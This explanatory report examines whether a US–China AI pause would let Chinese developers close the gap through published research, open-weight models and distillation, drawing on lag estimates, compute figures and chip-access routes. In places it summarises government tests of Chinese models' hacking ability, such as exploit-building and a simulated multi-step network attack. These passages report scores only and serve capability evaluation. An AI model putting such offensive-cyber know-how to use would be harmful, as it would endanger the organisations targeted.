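# Would a US–China AI pause let the trailing side catch up from published research and open models?

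## The claim that a pause helps the side that is behind

An AI pause is a halt in the training of more powerful AI models, whether by law, by treaty or by the choice of the companies that build them. Its supporters want time to learn how to control powerful models before anyone builds stronger ones. American companies, mainly OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build most frontier models, which are the most capable AI models at a given time. Chinese companies reach the same level of capability later. 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that publishes on careers and global risks, put this lag at about six and a half months in 2026.

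A common objection to a pause is that it would help China. If American developers stopped, their lead would stop growing, but Chinese developers could still learn a lot from their papers, downloadable models and paid services.

As of early December 2026, the United States and China had agreed to talk about AI risks and to set up a channel for AI incidents, but had not agreed to pause or slow any AI training. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reported no major breakthrough when the two presidents met in Shenzhen in November.

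### How a frontier model is made

A frontier model is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions or trillions of adjustable numbers called parameters or weights. Most of the work of setting these numbers happens in two stages.

The first is pre-training, in which developers feed the network trillions of words of text and computer code. The network repeatedly predicts the next fragment of text (a token), and the training program adjusts the weights slightly to make the correct fragment more likely. The resulting network has broad knowledge and can continue almost any text, but it does not reliably do what a user wants, so developers usually then train it on worked examples of good answers.

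In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks such as solving a mathematics problem or repairing a faulty program. A program, another model or a person grades each attempt, and training then makes the steps that led to high scores more likely. Developers call a set of tasks with its graders an environment, and good environments take money and skill to build.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, that all this takes. A common rule of thumb for pre-training is six operations per parameter per token, so a network of 100 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens needs about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Two developers who spend the same amount can still end up with unequal models, because one has better methods or better data. Algorithmic efficiency is how much capability a developer gets from a given amount of training compute, and the two quantities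 multiply:

effective compute = training compute × algorithmic efficiency

A developer with a quarter of its rival's compute draws level if it uses that compute four times as efficiently. This matters for China because its companies lack chips. According to 80,000 Hours, the United States has roughly 16 times China's AI computing power, counting all uses and not just training. Publications can help Chinese companies raise their efficiency, though they can't supply the missing chips.

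### What a rival can learn from outside

Economists call it a spillover when one developer gains knowledge from another without having to discover it. Papers, open weights and paid access each pass on a different part of a developer's knowledge.

A paper describes a method and reports that it worked. Knowing that it worked can be as useful as the description, because readers can skip the experiments that failed. Papers usually leave out the training data, the full code and the many small settings that make a large training run succeed.

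An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and train further. A rival can examine its structure, adapt it to new tasks and generate as much output from it as its chips allow. But the training data and code usually stay private, so the rival still has to guess how the model was made. Hajdari (2026), in *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit*, compares open models to a recipe published in full and closed ones to a restaurant dish, which overstates what open weights alone reveal. In the US–China case, open models also partly help the leading side, since most leading Chinese companies release their best models openly and the leading American companies mostly do not.

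Paid access shows a rival only a model's outputs, but in large numbers these are useful for distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. A developer sends the stronger model millions of questions, records the answers and any visible reasoning, and trains its own model to imitate them. 80,000 Hours likens this to copying a top student's worked solutions.

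ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, a December 2026 analysis, groups further routes for catching up under "drafting", a cycling term for riding in the leader's slipstream. Chinese developers can adopt efficiency gains that American developers have already proven, or train on the same environments and specialised datasets at a lower price. They can also learn from stolen secrets or weights, and from gossip at San Francisco parties. A pause would cut off some of these routes but not others, so how much each contributes matters more than how many there are.

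### The argument in steps

Set out in full, the claim needs four premises. The titles in italics are those of the sections that test them.

1. The leader has an edge, and a pause stops that edge from growing. (*How far Chinese models trail American ones*; *How the terms of a pause would change the outcome*)
2. The stock of public knowledge remains: papers stay online, open weights stay downloadable and existing models stay on sale. (*Catching up from papers and open-weight models*; *Training on the leader's outputs*)
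3. The follower can absorb that stock and turn it into stronger models with the chips it has. (*What DeepSeek's efficiency gains show*; *Catching up under a shared limit on training compute*)
4. The follower keeps advancing at a fair speed even though the leader releases nothing new. (*Whether the follower slows when the leader stops*)
5. So the gap shrinks. (*What the evidence supports*)

People who make the argument seldom state the fourth premise, and much of the disagreement turns on it. A little arithmetic shows why. Let the follower start *g* months behind. Let *s* be the leader's speed during the pause and *r* the follower's, each as a fraction of the speed at which both moved before. After *t* months the gap, in months of progress at the old speed, is

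gap = *g* + (*s* − *r*) × *t*

With a complete halt, *s* is zero, and any progress by the follower narrows the gap. A follower six months behind catches up in six months at full speed, or in a year at half speed. If the leader instead slows to half speed and the follower continues at full speed, the six-month gap closes in a year. But if the follower also slows to half speed, because it depended on the leader's releases, the gap stays the same. The objection that a dependent follower slows along with the leader is therefore stronger when the leader slows than when it stops.

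"Helps" is also ambiguous. Chinese developers already absorb American work without a pause, so their catching up during one would not alone prove that the pause caused it. The gap should be compared with the one that would have existed without a pause. A pause could also leave China closer to the United States but with weaker models than it would otherwise have had, because there was less to copy. Someone worried about the balance of power would count that as a gain for China, but someone worried about what Chinese models can do in absolute terms would not.

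### Four kinds of pause

The debate often runs together four policies that act on different premises.

| Policy | What stops | What continues |
|---|---|---|
| Common-limit pause | Training above one ceiling of compute or capability, in both countries | Training below the ceiling, where the follower still has room to climb |
| Freeze-in-place pause | Training beyond the level each country has already reached | Use, sale and study of existing models |
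| One-sided slowdown | Some American training or research | Chinese development, with no agreed limit |
| Release delay | Early access by outsiders to new models | Training, in both countries |

The claim best fits the common-limit pause, which lets the follower rise to the leader's level but no higher. A freeze in place, if both sides obey it, blocks the third premise because the follower may not train more capable models, however much research it reads. A one-sided slowdown puts no ceiling on the follower, which could in principle overtake the leader. A release delay undoes the first premise, because the leader's edge keeps growing in private, and it reduces the stock of published research and open models in the second. ChinaTalk also distinguishes slowing from delay. Its one-sided case restricts what American companies put into research, such as compute or the use of AI to automate AI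 research, while its delay case has them build at full speed and hold models back for safety tests.

Most people who argue for a complete halt want both countries to take part, as Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* pointed out in November 2025. Pause AI, a campaign group it quotes, wants a pause under a treaty that China would also sign. The proposal that has had the most attention in 2026 is milder. In September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called on the industry to "pace the frontier", and Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed but said "we do not mean 'stopping'", according to Asianet Newsable's *Slow Down AI?*. By early December both men said their companies had slowed internal development in recent months, and Altman said this had hurt OpenAI's competitive position. The Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI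 To Slow Down* reported those statements and the response of Gao Wen, a member of China's national AI advisory committee, who said "Development is paramount." If the two executives' accounts are right, a small one-sided slowdown is already under way.

### Who has made the claim

The claim dates back to the first famous proposal for a pause, an open letter published by researchers and technology executives in March 2023. It asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Tens of thousands of people signed. In April, Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, told an Australian newspaper that he opposed the pause "because it will simply benefit China", as Fortune (2023) reported. He wanted people to meet quickly and discuss guardrails instead.

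Schmidt's remark fits two of the four policies, the common limit and the one-sided slowdown. The letter proposed a common limit, which would have held back OpenAI but left Chinese developers free to advance up to it, since no Chinese company had yet matched GPT-4. But nothing obliged Chinese companies to comply, and if they had not, the result would have been a one-sided slowdown. ChinaTalk's *AI Race* developed the worry further, arguing that the competition has no clear endpoint and that even a brief difference in capability could have lasting consequences.

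The second statement people often cite is a November 2024 thread by the pseudonymous essayist Gwern about China as a "fast follower". *Gwern on creating your own AI race and China's Fast Follower strategy* (Larks, 2024) reposted nearly all of it on the Effective Altruism Forum. Gwern drew on Steve Hsu, a physicist and podcaster who had reported on conversations in China. On Gwern's reading, China was not racing towards artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system that matches people across nearly all intellectual work). Gwern thought it was content to let Americans get there first, then catch up a few years later and win the market on cost, much as the Chinese carmaker BYD did against Tesla.

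Gwern used the premise that followers absorb what leaders do to argue against racing, and did not discuss a pause. In his account, the first country to build AGI shows everyone else that it is possible, and rivals can then "borrow/steal/imitate" it. The winner has a year or two at most, and no plan for using them. His own edition of the thread, *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races*, adds the atomic bomb as a precedent, because American success guaranteed that the Soviet Union would want one. The thread therefore supports the premise but points to the opposite conclusion from Schmidt's, since a country that would lose its lead even at full speed has less to lose by slowing down.

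The thread is weak evidence about Chinese intentions. A commenter under Larks' post quoted the podcast transcript, in which Hsu spoke of national plans to build data centres and make chips to keep up in AI. Another commenter copied in a clarification from Hsu, which described coordinated planning between government and industry "to stay at the frontier". After the Chinese company DeepSeek startled the industry in January 2025 with a strong, cheaply trained model, forum users argued over whether the thread's claims still held. One participant in *Why Were We Wrong About China and AI?* thought it unclear that DeepSeek had refuted them.

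David Sacks, the White House "AI czar" until spring 2026 and since then co-chair of the president's science and technology council, has made the most prominent recent statements. They are less uniform than their reputation:

- In June 2025 he called the contest "a very close race", with China three to six months behind, as Struyk (2025), in *Trump AI czar hits back at ‘doomer cult’ and mass-unemployment fears*, reported.
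- In May 2026 he compared stopping AI progress to halting the US economy. Bove (2026), in *Trump’s former AI czar says the quiet part out loud*, treats this as a point about growth, and it has no bearing on China's ability to catch up.
- On 8 June 2026 he put the American lead at six to nine months and said that "every month counts". His target, in Fox Business' *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*, was licensing of AI on the model of drug approval.
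- On 17 July, a day after the Chinese company Moonshot AI released a strong model called Kimi K3, he wrote "This is how you lose the AI race". Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026) shows that he meant bans on data centres and government approval of new models. The phrase that America "cannot afford to slow down" is NDTV's paraphrase of his argument that week and not a quotation.
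- In mid-September, after Amodei's appeal, he told Anthropic and OpenAI to "go ahead" and slow down by themselves, while doubting that China would join any agreement, according to The Tribune's *Frontier AI slowdown debate intensifies as David Sacks urges voluntary action*. In CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, from the same days, he said that if America paused all development, the Chinese "will race ahead. It's pretty clear they're not going to stop."

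Only the CBS remark is about a pause, and that pause is one-sided. Sacks argues that China would refuse to stop, which would be a problem even if Chinese developers didn't read American papers. His "go ahead" was addressed to the two companies that he says are setting the frontier, so it is also hard to reconcile with a lead in which every month matters. He seems to object most firmly to government compulsion. 80,000 Hours adds that in office he pushed to loosen restrictions on foreign sales by the chip designer Nvidia, which is an odd policy for someone trying to protect a lead of a few months.

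People have also accused companies of wanting a pause for competitive advantage, either to catch up or to stay ahead. Fortune (2023) reported that the investor Vinod Khosla "80%" suspected Elon Musk of backing the six-month pause so that his own AI business could catch up. In 2026 another investor, Michael Burry, accused OpenAI and Anthropic of wanting a slowdown because it protects whoever is already in front. Schmidt thought a pause would help China, but people in China saw the September 2026 appeals as an American attempt to keep the lead, according to *Trump and Xi not likely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (2026). Both suspicions are reasonable, but they apply to different policies. A freeze in place would preserve the American lead, while a common limit would let China close it.

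## How far Chinese models trail American ones

Most estimates from 2026 put Chinese models four to nine months behind American ones. One analyst's figures for the Chinese model Kimi K3 range from about one month to eleven, depending on the measure.

### Looking backward and looking forward

Analysts can measure a lag in two ways. The backward-looking gap is the time since the leader first reached the follower's current score. The forward-looking gap is the time the follower will need to reach the leader's current best score. Nearly all published figures are backward-looking, because they require only past scores, while a forward-looking figure requires a forecast.

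*How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) illustrates the difference with a comparison from June 2026. The Chinese model GLM-5.2 scored 51 on an index run by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had reached that level 3.4 months earlier, which is the backward-looking gap. But Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 already scored 60, and nobody could yet know how long a Chinese company would need to gain the other nine points.

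If both sides improved steadily at the same speed, the two gaps would be equal. But progress comes in steps, because each company releases a new model only every few weeks or months. Suppose an American company releases one model in January and a stronger one in July, and in September a Chinese model scores halfway between them. The lag is two months measured from the July model and eight measured from the January one. The blogger scaling01 (2026) gives both kinds of lag in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* and adds a third, taken from smooth trend lines through each country's best models. Trend lines remove the jumps, but they can hide a real change of pace.

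The measured gap also grows by a day every day until the trailing country releases its next model, then drops at once. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, found that the Chinese lag was largest, at 14 months, in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4.

The forward-looking gap matters more for a pause, because once the leader stops, the follower has to reach the leader's present best. The starting gap *g* in the earlier formula is therefore forward-looking. The usual backward-looking figures are a fair substitute only if the leader hasn't just jumped ahead.

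### The main estimates and why they differ

Epoch's estimates use its Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one score. A simple average would mislead, because some tests are harder than others and not every model has taken every test. As scaling01 explains, the ECI instead estimates a capability *C* for each model, and a difficulty *D* and slope *a* for each test, choosing the values that best predict all the observed scores. The usual formula for this kind of model is

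expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

A model whose capability equals a test's difficulty should score 50% on it, and the test's slope sets how sharply scores rise with capability. GPT-5 has a score of 150 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The highest ECI score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) run their own tests. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covers only hacking skills. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) also covers software, science and mathematics. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reported an earlier CAISI result. The longest recent figure for the lag appeared in Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under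 threat as models may fall behind* in November 2026.

| Source | Comparison | Date | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best Chinese and best American models, on the ECI | 2023 to December 2025 | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| Epoch AI | Best open-weight and best closed models, on the ECI | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months on average |
| Epoch AI | The same | January to May 2026 | 4 months on average, or 6 on a stricter test |
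| Digital Watch, citing CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, all subjects | April 2026 | About 8 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, all subjects | July 2026 | About 6 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, hacking | July 2026 | About 4 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, hacking | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Tom's Hardware | Forecast for Chinese models | November 2026 | Up to 9 months |

The four-month lag for open-weight models in 2026 depends on a generous definition of catching up. Epoch AI recalculated the index many times on random samples of the benchmark scores, and counted an open model as level with an older closed one if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the recalculations. When Epoch required the open model to have the higher score outright, the lag was six months. The best open model was on average eight points behind the best closed one, a gap that takes about seven months to close at 14 points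 a year. Six or seven months is therefore a better figure to compare with Epoch's Chinese–American average. The comparison is still inexact, because American companies also publish some open-weight models and Alibaba keeps some of its best models closed.

The size of the gap also depends on what is tested. CAISI found that GLM-5.2, which the Beijing company Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) released in June 2026, was about level overall with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from December 2025. On hacking, it was level with a newer model, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 from February 2026. AISI found that the gap also differed between hacking tests. On 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting a flaw in a program, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best models released four months before it. In "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far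 as a model almost seven months older. AISI gives the simulation result less weight because it has few such simulations, and it couldn't tell whether GLM-5.2 stopped because it lacked hacking skill or because it planned poorly over a long task.

The gap in hacking ability narrowed from the six to ten months that AISI had measured through most of 2025. But the American models that GLM-5.2 matched date from February 2026 or earlier. In April, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps AISI had recorded, and no Chinese model had yet reached their level. The measured lag doesn't reflect those jumps, because it counts back only to American models that a Chinese model has matched. AISI warned that its result does not predict whether open models will make similar jumps.

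Tom's Hardware forecasts a gap of nine months but gives no calculation for it. The article starts from a September estimate by Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, that open-weight models trail by three to six months, and assumes that restrictions on chips and distillation will slow Chinese developers further. It also cites an Epoch measurement of a six-to-seven-month gap between the Chinese model GLM-5.3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

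There is some sign that the gap has actually widened. On the Artificial Analysis index in November, Claude Fable 5.2 led with 65 points, and Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best Chinese model, scored 47. That 18-point gap is twice the nine points between Fable 5 and GLM-5.2 in June. But Artificial Analysis had changed its index in the meantime, partly by adding tests on which Chinese models do worse, so the two gaps aren't directly comparable. The lag probably grew in the autumn, but these scores don't show by how many months.

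### Kimi K3 on different tests

Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and published its weights later that month. With 2.8 trillion parameters, it was by far the largest open-weight model at the time. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that K3 had beaten Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, then the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI, in the evaluator Arena's tests of web-page coding. Until then, American officials and executives had been reassured by estimates that the US led by six to twelve months.

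K3 looked almost as good in Moonshot's own table of 35 benchmarks. It beat Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12. The oldest of these three models came out only 49 days before K3. Taken literally, these results would put China a few weeks behind, though K3 lost to Fable 5 on most tests.

Moonshot's choice of tests explains part of this. scaling01 counted 24 tests of vision or agentic work, in which a model uses software tools to carry out a task over many steps, and another eight of coding. None covered hacking, long documents or advanced mathematics. K3 scored below GPT-5.2 Pro, then seven months old, when Epoch ran it on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems.

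There was no official ECI score for K3 yet, so scaling01 calculated a provisional one of 155.5 from the available results, with a 90% interval from 153.9 to 158.2. The same analysis then estimated the lag in several ways:

| Method | Lag for Kimi K3 |
|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index, nearest American models | 1.2 to 1.6 months |
| Artificial Analysis index, trend lines | 2.9 months |
| ECI, nearest American models | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
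| ECI, trend lines | 6.1 months |
| ECI, time for Chinese models to reach Mythos Preview | About 11 months (8.7 to 14.4) |

Agentic work and short coding problems make up 58% of the Artificial Analysis index, which scaling01 thinks measures everyday usefulness more than general ability. K3 may well have been only weeks behind on the work most paying customers want, and about five or six months behind in general ability.

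The last row is the only forward-looking estimate. After Anthropic gave selected partners access to Mythos Preview in April 2026, scaling01 estimated the model's ECI at about 161 and projected that the Chinese trend would reach that score in March 2027. Moonshot's and Z.ai's trends would each get there in a little under nine months. The forecast is rough, because the Mythos score is an estimate and the Chinese trend may change. But the forward-looking gap should be longer than the backward-looking one here, because Mythos Preview immediately raised the level Chinese developers had to reach without changing how long ago American models had reached K3's level.

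Government testers found K3 much weaker at hacking than its coding scores might suggest. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) used ExploitBench, in which a model tries to build an attack from a known flaw in the engine that runs web-page code in Chrome. K3 scored 32%, ahead of GLM-5.2's 24%. But it never achieved the most serious result, running its own code on the target, in any of the 41 tasks, while the strongest models did so in about 20. On "The Last Ones", a 32-step attack, K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. K3 finished the attack in one of ten attempts, compared with six or seven for the most capable models.

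Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, took these results to mean that Chinese models trail by about six months in hacking. In his interview with Froman (2026), *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, he put China six to eight months behind overall. According to The Decoder, the results fit AISI's earlier range of four to seven months.

### Unreleased models and benchmark tuning

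These estimates are based on release dates, so they can understate the American lead. Anthropic's employees had access to Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before its limited release in April. A model of about the same ability, Fable 5, became public only in June. Public models alone would therefore date this level of ability about three and a half months late, if the February version of Mythos Preview was already as good as the April one, which scaling01 could not confirm.

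Chinese companies also test their models before release, so only the difference in delay changes the lag. In their article, scaling01 suggests that more thorough American safety testing could add about a month. They also suspect that American companies were holding back their strongest models when K3 appeared, partly because of legal uncertainty over models that could help with cyberattacks or weapons. McGuire likewise told Froman that the leading American companies weren't releasing their most advanced models publicly. This would matter in a freeze in place, because the American side would stop with models that outsiders had never measured.

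Benchmark tuning also makes the lag look shorter. Developers can train a model specifically for well-known public tests, or accidentally include the questions in its training data. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 for coding, but the model did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench, a private test that CAISI wrote, which involves rewriting a program in another programming language. CAISI measured 42% for GLM-5.2 and 78% for GPT-5.5. On SWE-bench Verified, a public set of software repairs, the scores were 75% and 81%.

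Tuning may not explain all of this contrast, because strong models bunch together near the top of an easy test, and PortBench seems to be harder. But Epoch AI notes that open-weight models tend to do worse than closed ones on private benchmarks. Its *Open-weight models* reports that open models trailed by about seven months on Epoch's own test of whether models can follow the assembly of IKEA furniture from photographs.

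AISI thinks it probably underestimated the open models slightly, because it did not adjust its test setup to get the best out of them. That would make the gap look larger than it is. On balance, McGuire's estimate of six to eight months seems a better guide to mid-2026 than the four months in some estimates, and the time needed to match the best American models was probably longer.

### The compute gap

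Chinese companies stay this close with far fewer chips. The 16-to-1 American advantage mentioned earlier is a national figure. For individual companies, Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) found that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu combined, and OpenAI spent even more.

In April 2025 Heim, then at the think tank RAND, wrote in *Chinese AI Will Match America's* that the US had about ten times as much AI computing power as China. He explained that the gap between the best models is smaller because even American companies use only a fraction of their chips to train their leading models. A country with fewer chips can still concentrate enough of them on one strong model, but it has fewer left for experiments, for customers and for AI systems that help with research. Heim expected Chinese models to match American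 ones during 2025. They didn't on Epoch's index, where by December no Chinese model had passed OpenAI's o3, released in April. He also expected the chip shortage to hurt more as training runs grew. 80,000 Hours cites an estimate that compute alone should put China about 13 months behind, which is longer than the measured lag.

It is less clear whether the compute gap is growing. The ratios of ten and sixteen to one come from different estimates, so they don't establish a trend. Epoch AI found that the gap in training compute had grown, but not dramatically, and guessed that the gap in total compute had stayed about the same. It thought export controls and China's difficulties in making chips would probably keep the lag in capability from narrowing much over the next two or three years. Tang Jie, whom Epoch names as Zhipu's chief executive, has said that the gap between American and Chinese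 AI may be widening.

### Where China gets its computing power

China makes some AI chips, mainly those designed by Huawei, but it can't buy the most advanced chipmaking machines, which only the Dutch company ASML produces, and it is short of the fast memory that AI chips need. According to 80,000 Hours, only about 16% of Huawei's AI chips in 2026 used Chinese-made memory, and the rest depended on stockpiles, smuggling or slower substitutes. Some of Huawei's chips also came from abroad. Heim described how the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC made about three million chip dies (the pieces of silicon inside finished chips) for Huawei through a Chinese intermediary, in breach of export rules. Together they had about the computing power of a million Nvidia H100s, a leading American AI chip from 2023.

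American chips are still the larger source of China's AI computing power, and 80,000 Hours expects them to supply about two-thirds of it by the end of 2027. Chinese companies bought some of these chips legally, including more than a million Nvidia graphics cards that fell just below the limits in the export rules. In January 2026 the United States also approved sales to China of the H200, one of Nvidia's top chips, though Beijing told its companies to hold off to protect Chinese chipmakers. Smugglers brought in other chips, and one network moved or tried to move at least $160 million worth. When Malaysia began to require export permits for AI chips, Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80%.

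The largest route, at least until autumn 2026, was renting American chips in other countries. Export rules stopped Nvidia from selling its best chips to Chinese companies but did not stop those companies from using them in foreign data centres. Tencent agreed to rent chips from the American company Oracle, and ByteDance used a cluster in Norway, but most of the rented computing power was in Malaysia and Singapore. In 2025 four Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives, because sending their training data over the internet could have taken months. They had rented about 300 servers there and planned to fly home with the finished model.

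Kimi K3 may also have depended on chips outside China. McGuire told Froman that the White House claimed Moonshot had trained the model in Thailand, on American chips that export rules barred the company from using. If so, Kimi K3, the strongest Chinese model of the summer, is poor evidence of what Chinese companies could do with their own hardware.

The US Department of Commerce then tightened its rules on renting chips to Chinese companies. According to news reports that Tom's Hardware summarised, data centres in the region had spare capacity by November, and Zhipu had delayed new models because it had lost access to advanced chips. DeepSeek was trying to move its software to Huawei chips, which are much slower than Nvidia's. Huawei's forthcoming Ascend 950DT can perform about 2 quadrillion low-precision operations a second, while Nvidia's Rubin R200 can perform 35 to 50 quadrillion, depending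 on the workload.

Training and testing a large model takes months, so the new rules probably had little effect on most Chinese models on sale in November. If the government enforces them, their main effect should appear in 2027. McGuire wants to go further and cut Chinese developers off from American computing power altogether. He argues that a longer lead would give the United States time to regulate its own companies without letting China catch up.

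## Catching up from papers and open-weight models

Papers and open weights let a follower skip much of the search for ideas that work. The follower still has to run experiments and complete a full training run, and Chinese companies are short of chips for both. American developers benefit too, because most of the strongest open-weight models now come from China.

### From a published idea to a working model

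Copying an advance takes four steps.

| Step | What it costs | What a follower can skip |
|---|---|---|
| Learning that something is possible | Many failed attempts for the leader, almost nothing for a follower | Nearly all of it |
| Reconstructing the method | Weeks or months of skilled work, but little compute | Much of it, given a detailed paper or open weights |
| Testing at small scale | A large part of a company's research compute | Some dead ends, but not tests with its own data and chips |
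| Full training run | Around three months on thousands of chips | Most of it, but only by starting from an existing model |

News that something works can prompt others to copy it quickly. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile, which other runners soon achieved after Roger Bannister showed it was possible. In 2024 OpenAI announced o1, the first reasoning model, which works through a problem in writing before it answers. Several companies, including DeepSeek, released their own reasoning models within months, sometimes using several times less training compute. Epoch AI also reports a rumour that Anthropic reproduced the method about two weeks after the announcement. But OpenAI had probably finished o1 some time before announcing it, so even Anthropic would have been more than two weeks behind.

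The best-documented case is the reconstruction of AlphaFold 2, a model that predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its chemical sequence. When Google DeepMind showed the model's results in late 2020, outsiders knew only the outline of its design, such as that it compared the sequences of related proteins and used attention, a mechanism that lets a network weigh how each part of its input bears on the others. They didn't know the exact architecture, the formulas that scored its errors during training or the training tricks.

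A small academic team built its own version of AlphaFold 2, called RoseTTAFold, within about seven months. The team published on 15 July 2021, the same day as DeepMind's full paper. RoseTTAFold averaged about 80% and AlphaFold 2 about 90% on a measure of how closely predicted protein shapes match real ones, according to figures Epoch AI read off the published charts. Epoch AI estimates that RoseTTAFold took 1.4 × 10²¹ FLOP to train, about half as much as AlphaFold 2.

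So a capable team can reproduce most of a result from an outline alone. But RoseTTAFold trained for four weeks on 64 chips, which a university can afford. The largest Chinese language models took roughly 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, according to Epoch AI estimates quoted in ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). That is about 14,000 times as much compute as RoseTTAFold used. AlphaFold 2 is good evidence that methods are hard to keep secret, but it doesn't show much about how fast a company can copy a frontier language model.

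### Why copying doesn't remove research costs

If a follower could learn what worked just by reading, it should need few experiments and could spend most of its research compute on final training runs. Denain and Wu (2026) tested this in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, using documents that MiniMax and Z.ai published when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. They estimated what each company's released models had cost to train and compared that with its total spending on research compute. They already had a similar estimate for OpenAI.

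| Company | Research compute spending over a year | Share spent on final training runs | Other research compute per dollar of final training |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $5 billion | 9.6% | $9.40 |
| Z.ai | $216 million | 12.3% | $7.10 |
| MiniMax | $141 million | 22.6% | $3.40 |

MiniMax appears to save on experiments by learning from others, but Z.ai looks much more like OpenAI. Even MiniMax's figure is doubtful, because about 40% of its estimated final training cost comes from one video model, Hailuo 02, whose training compute is uncertain. Without the Hailuo models, final training falls to about 12% of MiniMax's research spending, although that is a lower bound because the spending total still includes Hailuo. Denain and Wu call the evidence inconclusive because it covers only three companies and has wide margins of error.

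In a later essay, Epoch AI concludes more narrowly from the same data that spillovers haven't removed the cost of experiments. That seems right, since both Chinese companies spent several times more on other research than on final training. But the figures don't show how much copying saved them. A company that skips one experiment may spend the money on another, and research spending also includes generating training data and training models that the company never released.

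A follower has to run its own tests because a method that helps one model may do nothing for another with different data, size or chips. Some methods also help more as training compute grows. Epoch AI gives the transformer, the design behind nearly all language models, as an example. A company with less compute therefore gains less from such a method, even if it copies it perfectly.

The full training run then takes about three months in Epoch AI's example, which is between a third and a half of a six-to-eight-month lag. Epoch AI also found that training runs for frontier language models had become about 1.4 times longer each year since 2020. It expects runs to stop lengthening at around nine months, because beyond that a developer would do better to start later with better chips and methods.

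Moonshot's case shows how much chips matter, even when a lab keeps every paper it already has. The company released Kimi K2 in July 2025, K2.5 in January 2026 and K3 that July. In November, people familiar with the company told Reuters that it expected the usual six months between major releases to stretch to a year or more if it lost all access to overseas computing power. Its next flagship, Kimi K4, might then arrive around mid-2027, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*.

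Z.ai's planned GLM-5.5, with about 3 trillion parameters, was behind schedule, so in November the company released GLM-5.4, built on an existing model of 750 billion parameters. Reusing a model avoids most of the computing power needed for pre-training. In VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a US think tank, said that limits on remote computing power would mainly affect the large pre-training runs behind flagship models.

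### What open weights give that papers don't

An open-weight model lets a follower further train a network that another developer has already paid to pre-train. After ChatGPT appeared in 2022, many Chinese companies built their first models on Meta's open-weight Llama (Stanford HAI, *Beyond DeepSeek*, 2025).

Training an existing model further can be very cheap. In a demonstration by the American start-up Thinking Machines Lab, one of its models retrained Qwen3.5-4B, a small open-weight model from Alibaba, in about four hours for $426. Thinking Machines reported that errors on unseen data fell by about 15%. But starting from an open-weight model only helps a company that has nothing better, and the leading Chinese companies' own models are now stronger than any open-weight model from the United States.

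A developer can also train a new model on the outputs of an open-weight model, a method called distillation. Running a private copy avoids per-answer fees, and no provider can cut off access. The copy also gives the probability of every possible next token, while a paid service usually returns only the finished text. Distillation originally meant training on those probabilities, which carry more information than the text alone about what the open-weight model has learned.

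The third benefit is that anyone who downloads a network can inspect its design, including how many layers it has and how they fit together, but not the data or code used to train it.

Thinking Machines Lab's first model, Inkling, shows how far a newcomer can get with published research and open-weight models. Former OpenAI chief technology officer Mira Murati founded the company, and it released Inkling's weights in July 2026. Inkling largely follows the design of DeepSeek-V3, according to Mynavi News' *元OpenAI CTO率いるThinking Machines、初のモデル公開 性能競争よりカスタマイズ重視* (2026). Both are mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer contains many small networks, called experts, and uses only a few of them for any token. This reduces the compute needed to train and run a large model. Each such layer in Inkling has two experts that every token uses and 256 others, of which each token uses six.

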